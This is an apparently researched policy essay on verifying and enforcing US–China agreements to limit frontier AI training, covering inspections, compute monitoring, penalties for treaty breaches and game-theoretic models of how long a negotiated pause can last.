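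An AI treaty could let states demand to inspect a suspected hidden site, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Any member of the convention can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other state has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no state has ever used this right. A state that requests an inspection risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. It may also have to reveal how it came to suspect the site, which would help the other state hide things better next time. The same right in an AI treaty might well go unused too.

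National regulators can check compliance much more easily. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and plants can't turn them away. Police can search a company's offices with a warrant, and a state attorney general can subpoena its records. The company may fear that officials will leak its trade secrets, but it doesn't expect them to use what they learn against it in a war. The trade-off that blocks many treaties is therefore much milder at home, except when a government wants to inspect its own military's data centres.

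### Which methods are ready

Verification researchers in China and the West have begun to work together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three approaches they consider complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. In Daley's example, inspectors and auditors would provide the oversight, cryptographic records the proof, and devices built into chips and data centres the infrastructure.

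Inspectors, cryptographic proof and devices in data centres each make up for a weakness in the others. Inspectors need little new technology but see a lot that they shouldn't. Cryptographic proof reveals the least, but it depends on hardware that somebody has to check and both sides have to trust. The devices can run day and night without a foreign official in the room, but engineers have to install them and inspectors have to make sure that nobody disconnects them.

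Cryptographic proof has support in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an August 2026 commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong argued for relying on it instead of political trust, but accepted that such methods are at an early stage.

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues made the most systematic estimate of what verification is feasible. They estimated that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources, such as money or chips for a shared project, because members can see what a joint institution does. States could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but they expected this to be possible after five years of serious effort. They rated systems for detecting emergencies "no" in 2025 and "maybe" after five years, and rules on AI-enabled weapons "very limited" in 2025 and "limited" after five years.

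Those ratings apply to what the United States and China discussed in 2026. Neither country can reliably check whether the other reports its AI incidents. An American official would have almost no way to find out whether Chinese commanders really take part in every military decision that uses AI, and that might still be true in 2030.

The forecast for data centres is in one respect more robust than it looks, because Harack and colleagues deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty has to cover that work. One scheme they think could work under these assumptions needs special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres, and a shared data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the results without revealing secrets.

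The forecast is weaker on politics because it depends on governments making the effort. David (in Somerville), a non-specialist who surveyed the research in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (1 December 2026), judged that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. Today, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The tools would matter most for switching the data centres back on, because monitors could then let ordinary work continue, which would make a pause much cheaper.

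Interest is growing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July, people from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. But the request does not itself provide funding, and the five years of serious effort may hardly have started.

Harack and colleagues mostly consider how to check computation in places that monitors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten are also fairly optimistic about this, but expect trouble from chips that monitors never find. The two studies therefore disagree less than their tones suggest. A good system for declared data centres could exist within a few years and still miss computation in an undeclared one.

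### When the rule covers research

Hidden sites would be an even bigger problem if governments tried to limit research as well as training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit both, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers get around a limit on compute. According to research they cite, about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size.

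Scher lists 28 ways to give governments more confidence that nobody is doing forbidden research. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at declared organisations and five at known chips, while three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28, including public statements by leaders and training for researchers, are not verification in the usual sense.

Governments could start soonest with familiar methods: spying, interviews, signed statements from several employees, and protection for whistleblowers. American financial regulators already give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties they help to collect, and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. These methods suit AI research fairly well, because only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and a secret project would need to recruit some of them.

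Automation would weaken this approach. If AI systems did the research, a secret project would need chips and a capable model but very few people who might reveal it. People would object less to the monitoring of software than to the monitoring of employees, but software is easier to copy and hide. Scher is uncertain how well research limits could be verified, and warns that governments could misuse the same tools to spy on citizens or suppress legitimate work. Many researchers would oppose a treaty for that reason alone.

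### Three inspections or seven

No method will catch every violation, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. They faced that decision in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Governments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake using instruments alone, and some cases could be settled only by visiting the site. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the United States asked for seven.

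Suppose instruments left 20 tremors a year unexplained, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they saw it. Three inspections a year would have a 15% chance of catching the test, and seven would have a 35% chance. If the Soviet Union tested once a year for five years, the chance of catching at least one test would be 56% with three inspections a year and 88% with seven.

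Calculations like this can show how much each extra inspection raises the chance of detecting a violation, but not how high that chance should be. An American who thought that one secret test could change the balance of power might find 88% too low. Another might find 56% ample, because the Soviet Union would gain little from a few small tests and would suffer badly if exposed. Daley says each government's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept.

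The gap between three and seven inspections was not the only obstacle, since the two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, but it was an easy one for critics to attack. Opponents of the ban in the United States pointed to a real technique for muffling explosions and assumed that the Soviet Union could use it easily. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be in practice. Both positions had some scientific support, and the total ban failed.

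A treaty on training runs would invite the same dispute. Negotiators could demand that monitors catch an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations with 90% certainty within a month, or with 50% certainty within a year, and engineers could estimate the cost of each. An American senator who disliked the treaty could then describe a way around it and call it unverifiable. Because the Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, verification may have to be good enough to satisfy a fairly sceptical senator.

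### Whether better monitoring can backfire

Daley argues that better monitoring technology, though it seems helpful, can make agreement harder, because the software that spots an undeclared training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. The inspected state therefore hands over less. The treaty's opponents use the resulting doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected state even more nervous.

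The Cold War cases mostly suggest the opposite. Better satellites helped make SALT I possible, and because they didn't need the other side's permission, the other side could not respond by withdrawing access. A better-designed sensor, which improved detection without revealing much else, helped make the 1987 missile ban possible.

The invented table from earlier shows when Daley would be right. For the fast weapon, monitors needed a 78% chance of noticing a violation, and scheduled visits gave them 80% at a safe level of exposure. Suppose better software raises this to 90% but also raises the advantage a visit gives from 5 to 7, which makes visits too dangerous to allow. If the same software lets records of use catch 80% of violations with an advantage of only 4, the two states can rely on records instead, and the software has helped. If records catch only 70%, no form of access is both safe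 and reliable enough, and the software has made the deal unworkable.

Data about AI may expose more of a state's secrets than photographs of missile silos do, because monitors can keep the data and analyze it again later. A state that hands over its computing records this year has to consider what its rival's software will be able to infer from them in five years. Later analysis would help less with enforcement, since discovering a 2026 training run in 2031 would be of little use. Requiring monitors to delete the data would reduce the problem, if the inspected state could confirm that they had done so.

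Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Monitoring systems should separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the other side collected and kept. The missile-factory sensor was a simple version of this. Daley acknowledges that nobody has yet shown it can be done for frontier computing against a determined government.

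His argument also assumes that both governments want a warning system. A country that expected a short lead in AI to become permanent would gain from secrecy and would refuse even a perfectly filtered system. There would then be no bargaining range, and better monitoring would not create one.

Where both states want a deal, they can start testing verification methods before they agree on limits. An international group of seismologists and other experts spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests, and negotiators later built much of that work into the 1996 test ban treaty. Daley thinks methods for AI are needed sooner than that and suggests short rounds of testing, which national agencies or unofficial groups could begin on their own. For instance, American and Chinese engineers could try to detect a staged training run in a data centre that holds no secrets, then publish how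 often they succeeded and what else they learned.

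## Making violations costly

Monitoring deters a state from breaking an agreement only if the state expects to suffer when others find out, or cares what they think of it. If American monitors caught an undeclared Chinese training run, or Chinese monitors an American one, the government that found it would have to decide what to do. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?"

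### What can follow a breach

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states suspend or end a treaty after a material breach, which usually means violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured party can do this alone. In a larger treaty, the other parties can suspend it if they all agree, and a state particularly harmed by the breach can stop applying the treaty to the violator. Except in urgent cases, a state must first give three months' notice.

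Suspending a treaty hurts a violator only if the violator would rather keep the treaty than see both sides abandon it. In February 2019, the United States suspended the 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles, saying that Russia had deployed a missile that violated it. Six months later the United States left the treaty, and both countries were free to build the missiles.

An injured state can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break international law but are lawful when used to make the violator comply. If China hid a training run, the United States could stop honouring a science agreement with China until the run ended. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve force. Lawyers disagree about whether states not directly injured by the breach may also take them.

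International courts need the accused state's consent to hear a case, and even then a great power can ignore the ruling. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted illegally by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States had withdrawn from the case, and later that year it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016, a tribunal rejected China's main claims in the South China Sea. It held that China had consented to arbitration by joining the law of the sea convention, but China boycotted the case and does not accept the ruling.

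The Security Council failed in a similar way over Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. International investigators found that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons, but in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions. The United States attacked Syrian military sites alone that April, and with Britain and France a year later. The convention's members did not take away Syria's vote in their organisation until 2021. The United States and China would not need allies to block sanctions against them, as Syria did, because each has its own veto.

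| Response | What it requires | Prospects against the United States or China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspending the treaty | A material breach | Possible, but it frees both sides from the limits |
| Countermeasures | An injured state that is willing to act | Good if that state has something to withhold |
| International court | The accused state's consent | A ruling is possible, but nobody can enforce it |
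| Security Council sanctions | Nine of fifteen votes and no veto | None |
| Sanctions by individual states | Large economies willing to bear some of the cost | Fair |
| Loss of reputation | Other states find out and care | Uncertain |

The responses to a violation that are most likely to work are those that other large economies can carry out themselves. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, counts more of these as penalties than lawyers usually do. States can organise sanctions against a particular violation, withhold a promised loan or technology, or exclude the violator from other agreements. Many of these steps need no special legal justification, because no state is entitled to a loan.

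Pressure of this kind has worked on both countries. In 2003, after World Trade Organization (WTO) judges ruled against American steel tariffs, the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush dropped the tariffs within weeks. In October 2025, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. By the end of the month, each side had agreed to suspend some of its measures for a year. But a government would probably endure more pressure for a lead in AI than for its steel industry.

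### Honest mistakes and deliberate cheating

Many scholars of international law think penalties matter much less than this suggests. The best-known are the Americans Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who argued in the 1990s that states mostly keep their treaties and that breaches are rarely deliberate. They blamed breaches on ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity, and social and economic changes beyond governments' control. They recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They regarded punishment as costly and likely to provoke retaliation, and noted that only major powers can impose sanctions alone.

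Some violations of an AI treaty would be honest mistakes, and sanctions would be a foolish response to them. A developer might do two linked training runs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations each and believe that neither counted towards a limit of 10²⁶. A government with a small regulator might not know what its companies were training.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this view the managerial school and answer it with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has not cut them. The orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras in her district may have switched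 to easier music.

States also choose which treaties to make. If they avoid those they would be tempted to break, compliance will be high and punishment rare, even if a more demanding treaty would collapse without punishment. Downs adds that successful deterrence would also make punishment rare.

Much of the Cold War record fits this account. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic missiles froze the number of land-based launchers at what the two sides already had or were building. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Downs and colleagues even call the Montreal Protocol shallow, because most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before countries ratified it.

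Some later arms agreements were much deeper. The 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and the 1991 START treaty cut nuclear warheads by about 40%, with no formal penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements exist, but suspect they looked deeper than they were because the collapsing Soviet system would have cut its forces anyway. That is plausible for START but less convincing for the missile ban, which the two countries signed four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

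Examples of deliberate cheating are also easy to find. Under the naval treaty of 1922, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%, which is hard to explain by vague wording or a shortage of administrators. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about or suspected.

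Oil tankers are a more encouraging case. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and ships routinely exceeded the limits. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Compliance was almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had them, and port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day. The managerial school credits transparency for the success, while Downs and colleagues credit the threat of detention. Both are probably right, since detention depends on someone noticing that the tanks are missing.

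An AI agreement could copy this by letting members bar a developer from their markets until monitors had certified its data centres. No international body would have to vote on each case, and the penalty would fall on the company that broke the rule. Such a ban would work best on companies with many foreign customers, such as OpenAI. It would not affect a secret government project, which sells nothing abroad.

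### How much punishment a deep agreement needs

Downs and colleagues use a trade example to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100% and consider cutting them by the same amount. Each benefits from the other's cut but could gain more for one period by secretly keeping its own tariffs higher. If one cheats, the punishment is that both return to full tariffs for a while. At an interest rate of 5% per period, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment of two periods to deter cheating. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19%.

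There is a limit because, as cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit. In the formula in Downs and colleagues' appendix, doubling the cut quadruples the gain from cheating. The next table uses invented numbers with the same structure. A cut of *x* per cent gives each country *x* − 0.01*x*² per period, and a country that cheats gains an extra 0.32*x*² once.

| Tariff cut | Gain per period from keeping the treaty | One-time gain from cheating | Periods of punishment needed |
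| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 32 | 5 |
| 20% | 16 | 128 | 11 |
| 30% | 21 | 288 | 25 |
| 40% | 24 | 512 | No length is enough |

With the 5% cut, a country that cheats and then loses 4.75 in each of the next two periods loses about 8.8 in today's terms, slightly more than the 8 it gained. With the 40% cut, a country that loses 24 in every later period loses 456 in today's terms, less than the 512 it gained. The treaty can't supply a large enough penalty for that cut by itself, so the rest has to come from something else the country values. If the other country could also permanently withhold trade worth 5 per period, the total loss would be 551, enough to deter cheating on the 40% cut.

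These figures assume that the other side always discovers cheating. If it discovers cheating only half the time, the 5% cut needs four periods of punishment instead of two, and the deepest cut that permanent punishment can support falls from about 37% to about 23%. Within limits, better monitoring can therefore make up for weaker penalties, and vice versa.

Impatience weakens enforcement even more. At an interest rate of 5%, a government gives the next period a weight of about 0.95. If it gave the next period a weight of only 0.7, because it expected the AI race to end soon, the threat of permanent punishment could sustain a cut of at most about 7%. A serious limit on frontier training would require a much larger change from the leading developers, so a government that impatient would comply only if it feared losing something besides the treaty.

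### What the record of treaties shows

To test whether states act as the tariff example predicts, Downs and two co-authors read fifty environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five referred vaguely to steps such as "appropriate action", and ten named specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. They then scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth, which they measured by how much behaviour had changed since states signed it. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

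That is a strong correlation, but Downs calls the depth score "admittedly crude". The score attributes every change since signature to the treaty, including changes that new technology or public opinion would have produced anyway. Governments that care a lot about a problem may also write penalties and change their behaviour without one causing the other. The correlation is better evidence that states want penalties in demanding agreements than that the penalties work.

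*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) examines whether treaties work. The team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts in an article for Democracy Without Borders. This left 224 studies that used statistics to estimate the effects of treaties, and the team combined the results of 82 in a meta-analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security did not.

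The team also compared features that negotiators can choose, and only enforcement showed the potential to make treaties more effective. Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the team's summary, gives financial sanctions on countries and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no association with better results. The team warns that future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort outside trade and finance, and may even do harm.

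Governments' agreements on AI so far consist almost entirely of the features that showed no association. Members of the Council of Europe's treaty will report on themselves to a conference that can't penalise them, and the American–Chinese incident channel has no known penalty for failing to report an incident.

The evidence is too thin to support the warning as it stands, particularly for AI. Few of the studies concern security, the field closest to an agreement on frontier AI between rival powers. Statistical comparison suits human rights treaties, which have many members and yearly data, but it is of little use for a missile agreement between two superpowers, because there is no second pair to compare them with. "Oversight" also covers very different things, and evidence about a committee that reads governments' reports on their own prisons reveals little about what satellites can do for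 arms control.

Selection is a problem here too, because states that join a treaty may differ from those that stay out, and treaties with penalties may differ from those without. Researchers had argued about this for years before Hoffman's study. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accept that selection can bias estimates of a treaty's effect, but argue that a treaty can both screen out states that don't intend to comply and constrain those that join.

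Hoffman's results also partly support the managerial school. The treaties that worked seemed to work mainly through socialisation, in which governments come to accept a norm as normal conduct, and less through longer-term legal effects. Downs and colleagues make a similar concession. They think that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but that governments know much less about how to bring these changes about deliberately.

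### Whether penalties scare governments away

Governments may not want to join a treaty that could punish them. Downs suggests that this is why penalties under the old rules of world trade were so weak. Politicians wanted to discourage frequent cheating by other countries, but also wanted to be able to protect their own industries in a severe recession without facing a heavy penalty.

Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015), in *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, tested whether penalties put people off a trade agreement. They recruited 95 members of the American policy elite, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and business executives, with an average of 22 years' experience. All of them read about a proposed agreement. In the version shown to a randomly chosen group, an independent body would promptly take away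 some of a violator's benefits, while the version shown to the rest had no formal penalties.

The participants first rated how likely they would be to join. The researchers then told them that the United States had a 50% chance of being unable to comply, and that failing to comply could damage its credibility. The share of participants who put their chance of joining above 60% fell from 64% to 37%, and the average stated chance fell by about 15 percentage points.

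That fall was only about three points larger in the group whose agreement had formal penalties, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The same researchers found that penalties made people more willing to join at first, presumably because they expected the penalties to keep other countries in line. The experiment shows that officials dislike making promises their country may break, but it gives little reason to think that penalties drive them away.

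The most patient participants became the most reluctant once they heard about the risk. Their willingness fell about 11 points more than that of the least patient. Hafner-Burton and colleagues measured patience by offering a choice between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60. Patient people presumably worried more about lasting damage, such as a poor reputation or later retaliation. Reputation may therefore restrain some officials more than Finke's argument about powerful AI states implies, at least while those officials expect their country to keep needing partners.

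The experiment tested only moderate penalties, on a subject where Americans are used to penalties. The researchers considered automatic punishment and financial transfers, but officials who tried out early versions found these implausible. A treaty that allowed foreign inspectors to close an American data centre, or foreign forces to attack one, might get a very different response.

Downs studied fifty environmental agreements and compared fourteen that began with broad membership and soft obligations to seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The seven achieved deeper cooperation, and their membership still grew by an average of 308%. Seven agreements are a very small sample, and a small group can more easily grow by a large percentage, but strict rules at the start clearly did not stop other states from joining later.

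### Penalties in a draft AI treaty

The most detailed proposal for punishing violations of an AI treaty is in the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, which would ban some research and training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Like an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), it borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and both countries would have to agree to any positive decision.

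| Step | Who can take it | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal complaint | Any member | The accused must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within 5 days |
| Challenge inspection | The council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours, and at most 20 inspections a year in one country |
| Extra monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, or a call for sanctions | The council, by consensus | The council has found a violation |
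| Sabotage, seizure of chips or military attack | Any member, acting alone | Credible evidence, and other measures first except in emergencies |

The draft treaty's deadlines are sensibly short. An accused state has five days to respond, compared with up to ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and 5,000 H100-class chips could do a lot of training in five more days. The voting rule is a more serious problem because it gives the United States and China, the two states that matter most, a veto like the one permanent members have in the UN Security Council. If either were the suspect, it could block the inspection, the finding that it had broken the treaty, and every penalty the treaty's own council can impose.

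Members could still restrict trade, freeze assets and refuse visas on their own, and the draft expects them to try such measures before using force. But force is the only measure that the treaty itself authorises a single member to take against another. This makes attacking a data centre procedurally easier than inspecting it, which gives members the wrong incentive.

Scher and colleagues include force because they believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could kill everyone, and that a clear threat of force would deter states from trying to build it. They limit force to what is necessary and proportionate. An attacker must publicly explain its purpose and stop once the danger has passed, and it may not seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions.

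That promise would be very hard to keep. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium plant, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. An American president could not count on a treaty to stop China from retaliating for a strike on one of its data centres, and a threat that both sides expect to lead to nuclear war is not very believable. The treaty also could not remove the legal objections, since the United Nations Charter takes precedence over other treaties and many states reject pre-emptive self-defence.

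The draft's condition for using force is also broader than it first appears. A member may use force to stop activities aimed at building superintelligence, but the definitions treat any unauthorised development above the limits as having that aim. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the permitted compute. If a company secretly trained another model with that much compute, other members could argue that the treaty allowed them to use force, although they would still have to show that it was necessary and proportionate.

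Monitors sometimes raise false alarms, and if every alarm leads to punishment, two complying states can end up retaliating against each other. Downs therefore recommends requiring more evidence before punishing anyone, but making the punishment larger. For AI, this would mean treating one suspicious electricity reading as grounds for an inspection and saving severe penalties for confirmed violations. Politicians would sometimes have to defend doing nothing about a suspected breach.

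### Getting around the veto

It may be hard to punish violators of an AI treaty by cutting off their supply of chips, though that seems the natural penalty. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, export controls are aimed mainly at states outside the agreement, and the council could order a member to give up hardware only by consensus. The United States could stop selling chips to China on its own, but it already refuses to sell the most advanced ones. It would have to relax its controls before it could threaten to restore them, and relaxing them would help China catch up.

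The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran handled the veto better, by ensuring that it could not block the return of sanctions. The Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but any participant in the deal could report a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September over the objections of Russia and China, which refused to recognise them.

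The WTO made a similar change in 1995, when it ended the losing state's power to block a ruling. From then on, a ruling stood and the winner could retaliate unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments of the time without stronger enforcement. But a great power may still be able to disable a court whose judgments it can't veto. The United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and after December 2019 the appeals body could no longer hear cases, so losing states could stall a ruling by appealing it.

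An AI treaty could use the same principle on a smaller scale. If a technical body reported that a member had broken the limit, an agreed penalty would follow unless both the United States and China rejected the report. The penalty could begin with extra inspections and escalate to losing access to other members' chips and cloud services. Governments would have to agree on each step in advance, before they knew which of them would be penalized first.

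The existing draft already makes the veto useful by requiring written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. If China refused an inspection, American inspectors could, without a council vote, withhold approval for its permitted runs until it allowed the inspection. China could do the same to the United States. The penalty is modest, reversible and available at once, though either side could abuse it to slow down a competitor.

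Domestic penalties could deal with many violations before they became disputes between states. The draft requires each member to punish people who do forbidden research and treats retaliation against whistleblowers as a breach of the treaty. If an American company broke the training limit and the US government stopped it and fined it heavily, China would have little reason to punish the United States. This works only while the government wants its companies to comply. A government that had ordered the training run would be unlikely to fine anyone for it, and would not have asked the inspectors for approval.

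## Keeping an agreement in force as AI advances

Penalties hold a state to an agreement only while the state is better off complying than breaking the agreement or leaving it. Governments make that comparison when they sign, but the same terms can lead to a different answer two years later. Companies install more chips and learn to train good models with less compute, and a country that was behind may catch up.

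### A limit that measures less each year

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At the lowest estimate, a developer could match a model trained at that limit two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which about 900 advanced chips could complete in a year. At the highest estimate, two or three chips would be enough.

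Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold to stop the same models. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, adds that the forbidden training would eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor.

Developers can also improve a model without another large training run. A finished model becomes more capable when it reasons for longer before answering, which uses compute for inference (running the model) rather than training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing legal thresholds and found that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

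Some of these changes would be hard to reverse. Barnett rates a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, because a later government can agree to them. But collecting chips that have spread widely would be difficult, and undoing progress in algorithms or recalling a dangerous model after its release would be almost impossible. Governments that let an agreement lapse for a few years might be unable to restore it on the old terms.

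### What it costs to deter a breakout

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long two rivals could sustain a pause under these conditions. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree that for three years they will continue safety research but not make their models more capable. Both keep installing chips, so each country's compute doubles every six months. Several of Gan's inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that has proposed that the United States and China agree to a five-year pause.

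Either country could attempt a breakout, a secret advance meant to gain a lead before the other can respond. The response window, *w*, is the time the other country has to respond. For a breakout by the follower, Gan sets *w* to the time the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level, initially 12 months. For a breakout by the leader, Gan assumes *w* is 12 months throughout.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
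| --- | --- |
| Both countries pause (*C*) | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not answer (*T*) | 3.2 |
| Both countries race (*R*) | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth 4, which they split equally unless one breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country, and breaking out successfully is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2.

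If monitors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up racing. The threat to restart is believable because racing is worth 1.0 to that country and waiting is worth only 0.6.

Suppose monitors would detect a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance that they find nothing within the window is e^(−*mw*). A country that cheats gets *T* if they find nothing and *R* if they catch it, so it prefers to comply when

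*C* ≥ *R* + e^(−*mw*) × (*T* − *R*)

Subtracting *R* from both sides, dividing by *T* − *R* and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w*

Monitoring costs each country *η* for each unit of *m*. A country will join only if cooperation, after it has paid this bill, is still at least as good as racing. That requires *C* − *ηm* ≥ *R*, which sets a ceiling:

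*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *η*

A pause can therefore hold only if

ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *η*

Both countries have to pass at the same level of monitoring. If their payoffs or windows differ, the level needed to deter the country more tempted to cheat must be no higher than the level the less willing country will pay for.

Gan sets *η* at 27, so the ceiling is 1.5/27, or 0.056. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires ln(2.2/1.5)/12, or 0.032, findings a month. This is below the ceiling, so the pause holds. At 0.032 findings a month, monitors would have only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, but this is enough to deter cheating because a cheat gains 0.7 by succeeding and loses 1.5 if caught.

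### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, neither country's models improve, so the gap between them looks the same as when the countries signed. But the country that is behind has more chips each month, so the later it starts a secret programme, the faster it would catch up.

| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
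| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The two limits on monitoring meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.89 months. After that, monitors could still deter a breakout, but paying them would leave each country worse off than racing.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
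| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months after a finding | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | It cannot start |

If monitoring costs half as much, the pause never fails within the range the model covers. By month 31.8, too little of the three-year pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

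Matched safety research helps by making cooperation less dangerous. In Gan's illustration, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises *C* to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

Cutting the follower's access to chips or to the leader's methods lengthens the response window (last row of the table), so American export controls could make a pause easier to sustain. But they also make one harder to negotiate, since China would hardly sign a deal that locked it into having less compute.

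The equations also imply that the window would stop shrinking if neither country added compute during the pause. But a freeze on new chips would hurt ordinary AI services too and make the pause much more expensive than it is in the model.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan also replaces the assumed catastrophe risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With those risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breakout. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible for the first six months, and the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

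Passing the test doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Even after both countries have signed and paid for monitoring, each does better by racing if it expects the other to race, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

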